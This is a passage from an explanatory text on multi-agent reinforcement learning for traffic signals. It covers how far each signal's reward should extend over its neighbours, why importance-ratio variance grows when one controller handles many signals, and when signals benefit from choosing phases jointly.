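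The third explanation, a shared goal, raises the question of how many neighbours' rewards a signal should count. *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio* analyses this for methods such as MAPPO. Counting only a signal's own reward ignores the harm it causes elsewhere, but counting every signal's reward adds noise from intersections it cannot affect. In a test game with 20 agents in a ring, each agent affected others up to four places away, and the estimates used for learning were most accurate when agents counted rewards over about that distance. For traffic signals, this favours rewards that cover a neighbourhood rather than the whole city.

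The same analysis reveals another cost of treating all signals as one agent. Methods of this kind reuse recent experience by weighting it with a ratio, the new probability of an action divided by the old one. A single controller multiplies the ratios of all its signals. If each ratio has a variance of 0.1, the product for *n* signals has a variance of

1.1ⁿ − 1

which is 1.4 for 9 signals and about 13,800 for 100. The estimates become useless long before that, even if the controller's policy is factorised and it never has to search the joint actions. Adding up neighbours' rewards gives the same expected learning signal with much less noise.

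An experiment to isolate joint choice would have to keep the observations and rewards the same and change only how the signals choose. Ding and colleagues' grid of nine signals comes close, and choosing in sequence brought only a marginal gain there. The benefit was far larger in Kuyer's tests, but the traffic was heavy enough to block the roads between intersections. The two results are compatible if signals need to choose phases together mainly when one signal's green light is useless without another's. In lighter traffic, a signal that detects approaching vehicles can usually respond well enough on its own.
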